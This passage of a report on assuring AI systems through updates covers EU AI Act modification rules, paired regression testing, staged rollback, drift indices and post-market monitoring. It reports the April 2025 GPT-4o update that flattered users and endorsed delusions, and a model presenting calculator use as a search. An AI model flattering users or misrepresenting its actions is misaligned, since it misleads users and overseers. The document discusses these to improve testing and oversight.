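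According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, a law firm's summary of Commission guidelines, a company that modifies another developer's model becomes the provider of the modified model if the change in generality, capabilities or systemic risk is significant. The Commission assumes the change is significant when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Few companies will come near that threshold. If a developer trained a model on 15 trillion words and the assistant's provider trains it further on 50 million, the second step takes roughly 1/300,000 of the original computing power. That step could still teach the model to stop advising users to go to hospital, so the threshold is a poor guide to whether the assistant has become less safe. The assistant's provider remains responsible for its own system even below the threshold.

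### Whether learning within limits counts as foreseen

The exemption for predetermined changes is hard to apply to a system that learns from its users. If the assistant adapts to the replies people rate highly, it may gradually recommend hospital less often, because people like reassurance. The provider planned for the assistant to learn but didn't plan this result.

CERRE reads the exemption as covering changes in performance that the provider anticipated and assessed, as long as they stay within the limits set in its risk assessment. This is more practical than a strict reading, which would cover only changes whose content the provider knew in advance. Hardly any learning system could qualify under the strict reading, because the purpose of learning from new data is to find out something the provider doesn't yet know. Under CERRE's reading, the provider could show before release, for example,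 that the assistant stops learning and returns to an earlier version if its miss rate exceeds 1.8%. The initial assessment would then cover the control on learning instead of every individual change.

Limits protect people only from failures that someone measures. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) concludes that high-risk agents cannot currently meet the EU AI Act's essential requirements if their behaviour drifts untraceably. This seems right when the provider can't reconstruct what an agent did or why its behaviour changed, but it is less clear for an agent with complete logs and narrow permissions. As of early 2026, the AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents or on behaviour that changes while a system is running.

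Another risk is that providers will set very wide limits. CERRE calls the scope of the initial assessment a strategic choice, because a broad scope makes later reassessments less likely. A broad scope is reasonable if the provider has tested all of it. A provider that only states that the miss rate "may vary with use" has foreseen almost any result without assessing any of them.

### Choosing changes that avoid the trigger

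Companies have a financial reason to stay below the threshold for a new assessment. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, cite estimates that complying with the AI Act can cost up to €400,000 for some systems. They expect some deployers to change a system's behaviour through prompts instead of fine-tuning so they can argue that they never modified the model. Providers may also describe the intended purpose very narrowly, which makes a customer who uses the system differently more likely to take over the provider's duties.

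These are hypotheses, and Yew and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence of such behaviour so far. The argument about prompts also looks legally weak, because the Act's test depends on a change's effect rather than the technique used. It could still work well in practice, because an authority is more likely to notice a retrained model than a new paragraph in a prompt.

Under a strict rule, a provider may leave a known fault in place if fixing it requires a new assessment. CERRE therefore wants routine updates to stay outside the rule for substantial modifications. Members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which have an interest in fewer assessments, provide support or input for its series of papers. CERRE also suggests that the AI Office consider periodic checks on whether many small updates add up to a substantial modification.

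A provider should compare each new version with the one that passed the audit, as well as with the previous version, because small changes can add up. Suppose the assistant starts with a miss rate of 1.2%, and each of nine updates raises it by 0.1 percentage points. The rate ends at 2.1%, above the limit, but a provider that compares each version only with the one before may never notice, because no single update looks serious.

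Live tests are another way for a changed system to reach the public without a new assessment. Companies often test a new version by giving it to a small share of users. CERRE notes that this could count either as research on the new version or as deployment of a modified system. If 5% of the assistant's users got a new version for a week, it would handle about 48 emergencies and, with a miss rate of 6%, miss about three. The Act's rules for testing high-risk systems in real conditions require a plan, registration and informed consent. Those rules seem appropriate here, because the people in the test face the same danger as any other patient.

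### When a changed system becomes a new one

All these rules work only if someone can tell whether a system is still the same. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) uses the example of a program that sorts emergency patients by priority to show why this is difficult. After an outbreak of respiratory disease brings in more older patients, the provider retrains the program overnight for about a month, adds fairness constraints and changes how it explains its results. The hospital's own engineers make further changes. Accuracy stays stable, so the provider insists the program is the same, but many clinicians disagree and want a full reassessment.

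Ferrario proposes that a system remains the same if it keeps its function, the requirements that define its correct functioning, and the level at which it meets them. The fairness constraints and new explanations change the triage program's requirements, so it counts as a different system unless the provider had planned the changes. This test is more useful than checking whether the code is the same, because a company can rewrite all the code without changing what users get, or make the system dangerous by changing one line.

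The answer still depends on where someone draws the boundaries between levels. In an example from Ferrario and Hatherley, the boundaries are at 68% and 90% accuracy. A fall from 91% to 89% would then produce a different system, while a fall from 89% to 70% would not. Ferrario's test therefore can't replace a decision about which losses of accuracy matter, but it requires the provider to write that decision down.

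*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) addresses the related problem of whether a change affects the model or the system around it. It defines today's models as the trained parameters and architecture, and a system as the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. So a new prompt or tool changes only the assistant, while retraining changes the model and therefore the assistant too. This distinction makes it easier to see which company made a change, but a change outside the model can be just as dangerous as one inside it.

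Ferrario also notes that the Act has no test for whether two systems in use at once are the same. Suppose 40 clinics run the assistant with slightly different prompts, and an auditor finds that one clinic's version misses strokes. Someone then has to decide whether the finding applies to the other 39. The question also arises when a provider wants to use one clinic's good results as evidence for the rest.

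An update can mislead users even when everyone agrees that the system is still the same. A nurse who has worked with the assistant for a year knows roughly when to trust it. After a permitted update, it may answer the same message differently, and the nurse may not know why. Ferrario and Hatherley call this "update opacity". They propose telling users only when a change is large enough to affect how much they should rely on the system, because people would stop reading the announcements if every update had one. Clinics using the assistant might get a short note: "Since Monday it has recommended hospital less often for headaches."

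### When only the users change

In the earlier example, a new mix of users alone raised the assistant's miss rate from 1.7% to 2.8%. Under Article 3(23), a substantial modification must be a change to the AI system, so this shift would probably not count as one, even though the assistant no longer meets its criterion. The provider must still monitor the system after release and correct it if it no longer complies with the Act, but a new mix of users does not by itself require a new conformity assessment.

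This can discourage providers from adapting a program when conditions change. In Ferrario's triage example, the outbreak had already made the program less suitable for its patients before anyone retrained it. The outbreak alone would probably not have required a new assessment, but retraining the program might. A provider that wants to avoid the cost of an assessment could leave the program unchanged and wait for the patient population to return to what it was.

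Gradual changes in how people use general-purpose assistants cause similar trouble. CERRE describes a company that gives an assistant to all its employees. HR staff first use it to summarize CVs, and some then ask it to compare candidates systematically. Ranking job applicants is a high-risk use, but no one decided to introduce a hiring system, and it is unclear when the company takes on a provider's duties.

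A provider can partly close this gap by applying the limits described earlier on the mix of users. The verdict would then no longer apply to November's mix, whether or not the law required a new assessment. The clinics could also write these limits into their contracts and require the provider to test again when the mix of users goes outside them.

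## How to test whether an updated system still meets its criteria

A changed system may need new evidence whether or not the law requires a new conformity assessment. Engineers use change impact analysis to find out which of the old evidence is still valid. They record which components and assumptions each piece of evidence depends on, then trace whatever has changed to the evidence that depends on it. According to *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* (2014), developers traditionally do this by hand, checking whether the evidence still supports its claims, whether the safety case reflects any new requirements, and whether its logic still holds.

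### Tracing what a change invalidates

The table applies the method to parts of the health assistant's safety case.

| Evidence or assumption | Depends on | An insurer redesigns its website | The provider retrains the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 failures in 1,000 test emergencies | Model, prompt, filter and settings | Keep | Redo |
| The test conversations resemble real ones | The users | Keep, unless the new site attracts different people | Keep, unless the model has trained on the test conversations |
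| Every website runs the tested version | Version records | Check that site | Redo |
| No website cuts off part of a reply | Page layout and length of replies | Check that site | Check every site |

A new model can affect a criterion that seems to concern only the website, which is easy to overlook. For example, if the website cuts off long replies, a model that writes longer ones could push the advice to call an ambulance off the screen.

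Software can follow the recorded links, as Fraunhofer IESE proposes for driving. In *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance*, Cheng, Doan and colleagues (2022) tag the parts of a safety case and turn each piece of evidence into a number or a logical formula, so that a query finds whatever a change has invalidated. Their example is emergency braking in a driverless factory vehicle. *Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus* (2024) describes a tool that finds the affected branch of an automated driving system's safety argument and reruns its tests. If a rerun produces the same result as before, the claims that depend on it may not need rechecking.

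These methods work best for ordinary software, where engineers can usually see which parts of a program use the part they changed. A neural network can't be divided this way because the same parameters contribute to many different answers. If the provider retrains the assistant on Spanish messages about headaches, it may also respond differently to English messages about chest pain. Every test of the model's behaviour therefore depends on the whole model, so any earlier test result may no longer hold after retraining.

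*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) compares two successive versions of Meta's small Llama model on the same 2,000 multiple-choice questions, each asked ten times. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 38.6%, but the new version was reliably better on 11.0% of the questions and reliably worse on 10.3%. It improved in law, economics and psychology, and got worse in physics. Another count in the paper implies that 13.5% of the questions got worse, so the exact share is uncertain. On either count, far more questions changed in each direction than the overall gain of 1.6 points suggests.

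Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tested several signals that might predict which cases an update will break, including the new model's confidence and how far its probabilities had moved from the old model's. The best signal varied with the task and the update, so an auditor who retests only the cases that look risky will miss some of the cases the update broke. Existing tools for explaining AI don't solve this problem either. Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, argue that these tools explain one version's answers, or compare two separate explanations, without establishing what the update did.

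A well-designed safety case can limit how much documentation an update requires. *The missing link* (2021) bases the safety argument for a car's vision system on its task, such as detecting pedestrians, rather than on a particular network. Retraining directly affects only the measured error rates, and software can recalculate the claims that depend on them. But someone still has to measure all the error rates again, and the argument covers only the kinds of error anticipated when it was written. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that changes to machine-learning components will almost certainly need extra checks for unintended behaviour.

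### York's transfer assurance proposal

Under current practice, retraining a safety-critical model means repeating the whole assessment and writing a new safety case. *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2023) proposes making this work proportionate to the change. The idea comes from transfer learning, in which developers freeze most of a trained network and retrain only some of its layers.

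During initial development, engineers write the safety case and build a monitor for each condition that would invalidate it. If they trained a speech recognizer only on adult voices, for example, they need a monitor that detects other voices. When a monitor raises an alarm, or a developer wants to improve the model, people analyse how the change affects the safety case. They may decide to restrict the system's use instead of retraining it. If they do retrain it, they choose a method that keeps as much of the old evidence valid as possible, then redo only the affected parts of the safety case and update the monitors.

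Suppose the health assistant's provider adds 500 messages about strokes to its training data. It has to justify how it collected and labelled those messages, but it can keep its evidence about the older data, which saves doctors from rechecking the older labels. The case for relying on old test results is weaker, because even if the provider freezes nine tenths of the network, every answer still passes through the retrained tenth and can change.

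Picardi and colleagues acknowledge that they have no strategy yet for assuring only part of a model that learns in steps. They also offer no guidance on when to collect more data and when to restrict the system's use. Their proposal is therefore more useful for organizing a reassessment than for deciding which behavioural tests to skip.

### Old and new versions on the same cases

If the provider has to rerun the tests, it should give the old and new versions the same cases. For example, both versions of the health assistant could answer the same 2,000 emergency messages.

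| | New version advises urgent care | New version fails to |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version advises urgent care** | 1,946 | 30 |
| **Old version fails to** | 18 | 6 |

The old version fails 24 times (1.2%) and the new one 36 times (1.8%). Only the 48 cases on which they differ affect the comparison. If b is the number that only the new version fails, c the number that only the old version fails, and n the number of cases:

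difference = (b − c) / n = (30 − 18) / 2,000 = 0.6 percentage points

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n ≈ 0.35 points

upper 95% limit = 0.6 + 1.645 × 0.35 ≈ 1.2 points

McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results, finds no significant difference here (p is about 0.11), but the evidence may be too weak to show one. In a real example from *PriorProof* (2026), a program and a language model judged the same 76 pairs of mathematical proofs for novelty. Only the program agreed with human raters on 8 pairs, and only the language model did on 15. This difference is not significant (p = 0.21), but by the formula above, the program could still be up to 19 points worse.

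A non-inferiority test works like CSIRO's baseline pattern. The new version passes only if the upper limit on the difference is below a margin fixed in advance. With a margin of 1 point, the assistant's update fails because it could be 1.2 points worse.

Pairing helps most when both versions fail the same cases. If they had shared 20 failures instead of 6, with the same totals of 24 and 36, the upper limit would have fallen to 0.97 points and the new version would have passed. The number of cases needed depends on how much worse the new version is. If the two versions were equally good but gave different results on 2.4% of cases, the new version would need about 1,500 cases for an 80% chance of passing. If it were 0.6 points worse, it would need about 9,300 cases for the same chance.

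A margin of 1 point is too large for this assistant. The old version misses 1.2% of emergencies, so a version 1 point worse would miss 2.2% and break the 2% limit. The provider therefore has to test the new version against that limit as well as against the old version. With 36 failures in 2,000, the upper confidence bound on the new version's failure rate is about 2.4%, so it fails that test too.

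Doctors should also read the 30 new failures, which are few enough to examine one by one. If 20 of them concern strokes, the provider has found a pattern that the average doesn't show. These failures are also dangerous because the clinics' nurses haven't learned to expect them.

Language models can answer the same message differently each time, so some of the 48 differences may be chance. Compared with Cacioli's repeated tests, a single answer per question missed 42% of the reliable changes, and 25% of the changes it did show were noise. The provider can reduce this problem by running each case several times, for example ten, as long as it still counts the results as 2,000 cases and not 20,000.

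An AI grader adds another source of error. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested five updates of language models that score essays. None of the new versions proved equivalent to the old one in its agreement with human scores, and all five changed how strictly the model graded. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) found that updating a judge changed more of its verdicts than running the same version twice. If the grader changes between May and June, a provider comparing the two months' grades can't tell whether a difference comes from the grader or the system being tested.

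The same grader should therefore mark both versions. The provider should also store the old version's replies so that it can have them graded again later. During the essay study, a model company restricted access to one of the judges, and an assistant's old model can become unavailable in the same way.

### Failure rates of training recipes

Retraining adds another source of chance. Two training runs with the same data and settings can produce different models, because the software sets some starting values and the order of the data at random. Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026) argue in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* that anyone who retrains routinely should therefore judge the whole training recipe. They use "recipe" to mean the base model, data, settings, software and anything else that determines the resulting model, apart from these random choices. A released model is one sample from its recipe,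 so good test results for it don't show how the next run will turn out.

Choi and colleagues trained models to recognize made-up answers. A provider could use such a model to filter an assistant's replies. They combined nine base models with four amounts of training data to make 36 recipes, and ran each recipe 59 times. A run failed if its model scored below 0.70 on balanced accuracy, where guessing scores 0.50. They accepted a recipe only if they could show, with 90% confidence, that at most 10% of its runs fail.

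| Recipe | Failed runs | Upper limit on failure rate | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0 of 59 | 3.8% | Yes |
| DeBERTa-v3-base | 3 of 59 | 11.0% | No |
| RoBERTa-large | 12 of 59 | 28.6% | No |
| BERT-base settings, with dialogue data | 20 of 29 | 80.3% | No |

Reporting an average, as is usual, would have hidden the problem. RoBERTa-large averaged 0.884, well above the required score, even though a fifth of its runs failed, some of them no better than guessing, because most runs scored about 0.97. Of the 27 recipes whose average was high enough, 15 failed in more than 10% of their runs. Choi and colleagues' rule accepted only nine recipes. When they applied the rule to half of each recipe's runs, the other half exceeded the 10% failure limit in 0.6% of acceptances, compared with 48% when they accepted recipes by their average.

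The calculation is the same as for failure-free emergencies. Supporting a 10% limit on the failure rate at 90% confidence takes at least 22 training runs without a failure. A 5% limit at 95% confidence takes at least 59, and a 1% limit at 99% takes at least 459. The 59 runs took less than seven minutes for BERT-base and about 2.6 hours for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3. The developer of a leading general model can't train it 59 times, so the method suits companies that adapt an existing model.

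Even if the provider tests each new model and discards the bad ones, as Choi and colleagues agree it should, the recipe's failure rate still matters because tests are sometimes wrong. Suppose a release test passes every good model and one bad model in ten. About one released model in 41 is bad if the recipe produces bad models 20% of the time, compared with about one in 990 if it produces them 1% of the time.

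A bigger problem, shown in the last row of the table, is that the BERT-base settings never failed on the original task but failed in most runs on dialogue data. The failure rate can change with the training data, so a provider that retrains every quarter on recent conversations can't rely on the rate it measured last year. It has to repeat the runs on each new set of data or show that the difference in data doesn't affect the failure rate. Few developers publish even the basic figures. In a survey of 300 fine-tuned models on the Hugging Face platform, Choi and colleagues found three that reported results from more than one training run and none that reported how often training failed.

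### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update can change behavior that the criteria don't cover. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone, including new ways of using people's feedback, ChatGPT's memory of its users, and fresher data.

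The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests, which cover subjects such as mathematics, coding and general chat. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which compares the reactions of users given the new version with those of other users. The small number who tried the update seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It weighed the testers' doubts against the good results and released the update.

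The updated GPT‑4o flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. It also endorsed harmful and delusional statements, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the behaviour to too much focus on short-term feedback. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to the same account.

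The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the model's sycophancy. The update trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI's A/B tests use the same ratings to measure success. If people reward flattery, a model that learns to flatter them will get better test results for doing so. OpenAI also believes the changes together weakened the training signal that had kept sycophancy in check, so testing each change separately was not enough.

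OpenAI then changed its release criteria. It said problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality could block a release, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B results were good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a version first, and announce even subtle updates and their known limitations. These rules would probably have made the testers' doubts count for more in April, but someone still has to decide how much doubt is enough to stop a release.

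Software can help by looking for differences that nobody listed in advance. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that gives two versions of a model the same prompts and has a language model describe how their answers differ. A second language model then uses the description to judge which version wrote answers to new prompts. If it can't tell the versions apart, the method discards the description. When the researchers secretly gave one version a personality trait, the method found the trait in every trial. It might have flagged a new habit of agreeing with users, but only if the prompts gave the model something to agree with.

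### Replaying real conversations before release

A provider can make its test cases more realistic by taking them from recent use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes removing the old model's last reply from a conversation and having the new model write one instead. OpenAI did this with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, after removing identifying details, and compared its predicted rates of 20 kinds of bad behaviour with the rates after release. The typical prediction was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be predicted as 15.

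*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports that where a rate changed by at least half, the replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. For GPT-5.4, however, the replay was no better on average than assuming that nothing would change. Its worst error was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2.

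Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulated and real software, such as web tools, rather than from changes in what users asked. This is encouraging because engineers can improve a simulation. But these results cover only successive versions of one product over a few months, and a newspaper article could change who uses the health assistant much more.

The replay also covers only one reply. If the old assistant asked a man how long his chest had hurt, his next message in the record answers that question. The new assistant might have asked something else, and the record doesn't include his answer to that.

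### Staged release and rollback

A staged release can show how people respond to the new version. The provider gives it to a small share of users, checks the results and gradually includes more people. If something goes wrong, the provider can roll back, returning everyone to the earlier version.

The early stages provide little evidence about rare failures. At 50,000 emergencies a year, 1% of the assistant's users produce about ten emergencies a week, so collecting 149 would take around 15 weeks. Suppose the provider rolls back the new version if it misses at least three of its first 50 emergencies. A version with a 1.2% miss rate would trigger a rollback 2% of the time, and one with a 6% miss rate would trigger it 58% of the time. The rule will therefore often fail to catch a bad update, though it can catch a disastrous one.

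Early users may also differ from later ones. Suppose an update doubles the miss rate for carers from 6% to 12% and changes nothing else. The provider starts with volunteers, of whom 95% write in their first language, 4% write in a second language and 1% are carers writing for someone else. The overall miss rate among these volunteers rises only from 1.17% to 1.23%. With November's mix of users, it would rise from 2.8% to 3.7%.

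The provider can avoid volunteer bias by choosing early users at random, or by deliberately including clinics with many carers. Neither method can include people who start using the assistant after the trial. A short trial also can't show how people's behaviour changes as they get used to a new version. OpenAI admitted it had not fully accounted for this with GPT-4o.

Rolling back an update limits how long a mistake lasts but can't undo the harm already done. OpenAI finished releasing its update on Friday, 25 April 2025, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong with the model's behavior. Late that night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the damage, and on Monday it began a full rollback that took about 24 hours. If the health assistant's miss rate rose from 1.2% to 6% for four days, it would miss about 26 more emergencies than usual.

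The emergency prompt was also a change, made with little time for testing. A provider can prepare by testing a fallback prompt in advance and rehearsing the rollback. The provider also has to keep the old version running or be able to restart it, which may be impossible if the model belongs to a supplier. If the provider retrained the assistant because its users had changed, the old version may no longer meet the criteria either.

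## How criteria are checked while the system is in use

Even a good test before release covers only past users. To find out whether the health assistant still meets its 2% limit in November, someone has to keep collecting evidence while people use it. ETSI's specification for continuous auditing, the source of the earlier example about leaked personal data, sets out a repeating cycle for this. Fraunhofer FOKUS, a German research institute that helped to write the specification, describes it in *Continuous auditing of AI systems in accordance with the EU AI Act* as the first to allow continuous, automatic tracking of legal requirements for AI. ETSI acknowledges that the AI Act doesn't explicitly require this method, but expects that future standards will probably require something like it.

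### The assessment cycle

Each cycle starts on a planned occasion, such as a weekly check or the release of a new version, or after an event such as a fall in performance, a security problem or a large change in the incoming data. Software then collects evidence such as logs, user messages and replies, calculates the metrics, and compares them with thresholds set in advance. It reports the system as compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant. If the result is bad, the system loses its conformity status or gets a lower one. The provider then has to correct the problem, and the next cycle shows whether the correction worked.

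ETSI describes three paths from the report to a verdict.

| Path | Who gives the verdict | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | The provider | Its own review of the report |
| Third-party assessment | An independent outside body | The provider's report and evidence, possibly sent automatically |
| Certification | An accredited certification body | A report from one of the other two paths, with its evidence |

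Certification could lead to a "living certificate", which the certification body's software renews or revokes as new data arrive. The provider would be liable for the integrity of the data, and the certification body for correct and impartial decisions. A clinic would no longer have to rely on a certificate that was accurate a year ago, although the certificate would be only as reliable as the metrics it is based on.

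### A drift alarm in a demand forecast

In ETSI's second example, a fictional company, ACME Retail Analytics, supplies an online shop with a model that predicts the next week's sales of thousands of products. The model learned from past sales, so a new trend or a competitor's campaign can make its forecasts wrong and leave the shop with too much or too little stock. ACME therefore compares live data with the training data every day and after each new release. It uses the population stability index (PSI), a common measure of drift, and sets a limit of 0.20.

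In the first week of August 2025, the index reaches 0.27 after three days in a row above the limit. The automatic report changes the model's status to "non-conformant (temporary)". ACME has until 15 August to retrain the model on recent data and adjust how it scales the inputs.

The drift index works as an alarm, but a lower index at the next check is weak evidence that retraining fixed the problem. The index compares live data with training data, so retraining on recent data lowers it even if the new forecasts are no better. ACME will know within a week how much the shop actually sold, and could then measure the error of its forecasts. That error is better evidence that the problem is solved, although the drift index gives an earlier warning.

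The example also leaves open whether the shop should keep ordering stock from the forecasts until 15 August. The health assistant's provider and the clinics would need to decide in advance how to use the assistant after it fails a check. They might agree that the assistant refers everyone with a new symptom to a nurse until it passes the check again.

### What the population stability index measures

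If q is a group's share at the time of the assessment and p is its share now, the index is:

PSI = sum over all groups of (p − q) × ln(p / q)

A group adds a positive amount whether its share rose or fell. The calculation for the health assistant's emergencies is as follows.

| Who writes | May (q) | November (p) | (p − q) × ln(p / q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients writing in their first language | 80% | 50% | 0.141 |
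| Patients writing in a second language | 15% | 35% | 0.169 |
| Carers writing about someone else | 5% | 15% | 0.110 |
| **PSI** | | | **0.42** |

ETSI quotes a rule of thumb that an index below 0.1 means the data are stable and one above 0.25 means major drift. The index for November's mix is far above 0.25, so it would trigger an alarm at ACME's limit of 0.20.

However, the alarm would come too late. If the mix moves steadily from May's to November's, the assistant's miss rate passes 2% when the index is only about 0.04, which counts as stable under the rule of thumb. When the index reaches 0.20, the assistant already misses about 2.4% of emergencies.

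The index also cannot detect changes in the miss rates within groups, because it uses only the groups' shares. Suppose the mix stays as it was in May, but a new illness with unfamiliar symptoms doubles the miss rate in every group, to 2%, 8% and 12%. The overall miss rate rises from 1.7% to 3.4%, but the index stays at zero. The index can also trigger an alarm when the overall miss rate falls. If the shares change to 97%, 2% and 1%, the overall miss rate falls to 1.1%, but the index is 0.36.

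The provider would do better to apply each group's failure rate from May to that group's current share, and raise an alarm when the estimated overall rate gets close to 2%. This would solve the problem of late and needless alarms, but the provider would still miss changes in the failure rate within a group, because the estimate assumes those rates are the same as in May.

### Indicators tied to the safety case

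UL 4600, the American standard for self-driving products, uses safety performance indicators to check criteria while the system is in use. In slides for a mining safety group, Fratrik and Nneji (2020) explain that these indicators show whether the system behaves safely, whether the assumptions in its safety case are true, and whether data from the field look as expected. When an indicator raises an alert, the company looks for the root cause, which may lie in its tests, its training data or its operating procedures. It then corrects the cause and uses the field data to improve the vehicle and the safety case.

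A safety performance indicator measures performance as an ordinary metric does, but it also has a threshold and a link to a particular safety claim, so an alert shows which part of the safety argument no longer holds. Suppose a driverless car's safety case assumes that a pedestrian steps out in front of the car once in 1,000 miles, but on real streets it happens once in 200 miles. Even if the car has braked in time on every occasion, the company has probably underestimated the risk of hitting someone by a factor of about five. An indicator that tracks how often pedestrians step out can reveal this before anyone gets hurt.

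The table applies the idea to four assumptions in the health assistant's safety case.

| Assumption | Ordinary metric that could miss a problem | Safety performance indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Next year's users will resemble last year's | Number of conversations | Patients writing in their first language account for at least 75% of emergencies, and carers for at most 8% |
| The developer does not change the model under the same name | Average reply time | Of 200 fixed emergency messages sent every day, at most 4 get a reply without advice to seek urgent care |
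| No website cuts off part of a reply | Hours that each website is online | A program opens every website daily and finds the whole of a long test reply |
| People read the advice and can get to a hospital | Star ratings | Of the users who agree to a follow-up call, at least 90% understood the advice and could reach a hospital |

These indicators are more useful than a general drift index because each one tests a specific reason for believing the assistant is safe. But they cover only the assumptions someone wrote down. The last indicator also covers only people who agree to a call, which probably excludes those who ended up in intensive care.

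### NIST's six categories

Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) took a broader view of what to monitor. Their report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, draws on 87 papers and three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. It sorts monitoring into six categories, shown here with examples for the health assistant.

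| Category | What it concerns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Share of emergencies missed |
| Operations | Whether the service is consistent | Whether every website gets a reply at three in the morning |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact | Whether users understand that they should go to hospital now |
| Security | Attacks and misuse | Whether text hidden in an uploaded document can change the advice |
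| Compliance | Laws, standards and other rules | Whether the provider reported every serious incident |
| Large-scale impacts | Wider effects on people | Whether hospitals fill up with people who didn't need to come |

The audit's only criterion belongs to the first category. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, and Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected them. The medical study in which language models did well alone but poorly with members of the public is consistent with this. Still, the comments show what practitioners find difficult, not how common each problem is, and the report tests no solutions.

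NIST's *New Report* treats the relationship between monitoring and auditing as an open question. A reasonable answer is that monitoring becomes part of an audit when someone compares the results with stated criteria and records a verdict, whereas a dashboard that nobody has to act on is only monitoring.

### Finding failures that nobody labels

Because correct labels may arrive late or never, the provider has to look for failures itself. It can pay doctors to read a random sample, but most conversations aren't emergencies. If the assistant has a million conversations a year, 50,000 of them emergencies, a sample of 1,000 contains about 50 emergencies and, at May's rate, about one the assistant missed. Doctors would have to read 20,000 conversations to find about 1,000 emergencies. The provider can save work by sampling more heavily from conversations that mention chest pain or bleeding. It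 still needs to sample some conversations at random, because people may describe an emergency in words nobody thought to search for.

Many companies therefore use a language model as a grader. Participants in the NIST workshops were unsure how to combine such graders with human reviewers, who can't keep up with a large system. The grader's own errors matter a great deal when failures are rare. Suppose it catches 90% of missed emergencies but also flags 3% of the emergencies that the assistant handled correctly. At a true miss rate of 1.7%, it flags about 4.5% of emergencies, so the assistant appears to fail. A provider that knows both error rates can correct for them by rearranging the earlier formula for the personal-data scanners:

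true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

This gives (4.5 − 3) / (90 − 3), or 1.7%. The correction is sensitive to the false-alarm rate, though. If that rate is 2%, the same 4.5% implies a true miss rate of 2.8%, and if it is 4%, the miss rate is only 0.6%. To measure the false-alarm rate to within one percentage point, doctors would have to label about 1,100 correctly handled emergencies, and repeat this after each update of the grader.

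The grader is more useful for choosing what the doctors read. At May's rates, it would flag about 2,240 of the year's 50,000 emergencies, including 765 of the 850 real misses. The doctors could read all 2,240. The other 85 misses would be among the 47,760 emergencies that the grader did not flag, so the doctors also need to read a random sample of those. The random sample is especially important if the grader and the assistant use the same model, because a model that mistakes a heart attack for indigestion may make the same mistake when grading.

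Complaints cost the provider little to collect and can reveal problems that nobody expected, but they are a poor measure of how often the assistant fails. In that same year, the assistant would miss 400 emergencies among patients writing in their first language and 300 among those writing in a second. If 5% of the first group complain but only 1% of the second, the provider receives 20 complaints from the first group and three from the second, although the assistant fails the second group four times as often. Patients who die can't complain, and those who recover at home may never learn that the advice was wrong.

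Surveys have similar problems. One workshop participant told Rao and colleagues that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy. Public databases of AI incidents each use their own criteria, and another participant said that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. The provider should therefore treat a complaint as a reason to search for similar failures. If a carer reports that the system missed a stroke, doctors can read other conversations about strokes to find out whether it was an isolated case.

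### Monitoring duties in the EU

Under the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must carry out post-market monitoring. The Act's definition, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*, covers collecting and reviewing experience from a system's use to find out whether the system needs immediate corrective or preventive action. Providers must include a monitoring plan in the technical documentation. The European Commission was due to adopt a binding template for this plan by February 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, replaced the binding template with guidance that includes a template, due by 2 September 2027.

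Providers must also report serious incidents, such as a death or serious harm to someone's health. They normally have at most 15 days after learning of the incident, or ten if someone died. These deadlines do little good if nobody tells the provider about the incident. Reports usually go to a national authority, but under the amendment they go to the EU's AI Office for certain systems, mainly those built on a general-purpose model from the same company or group. The health assistant runs on another company's model, so its provider would normally report to the national authority.

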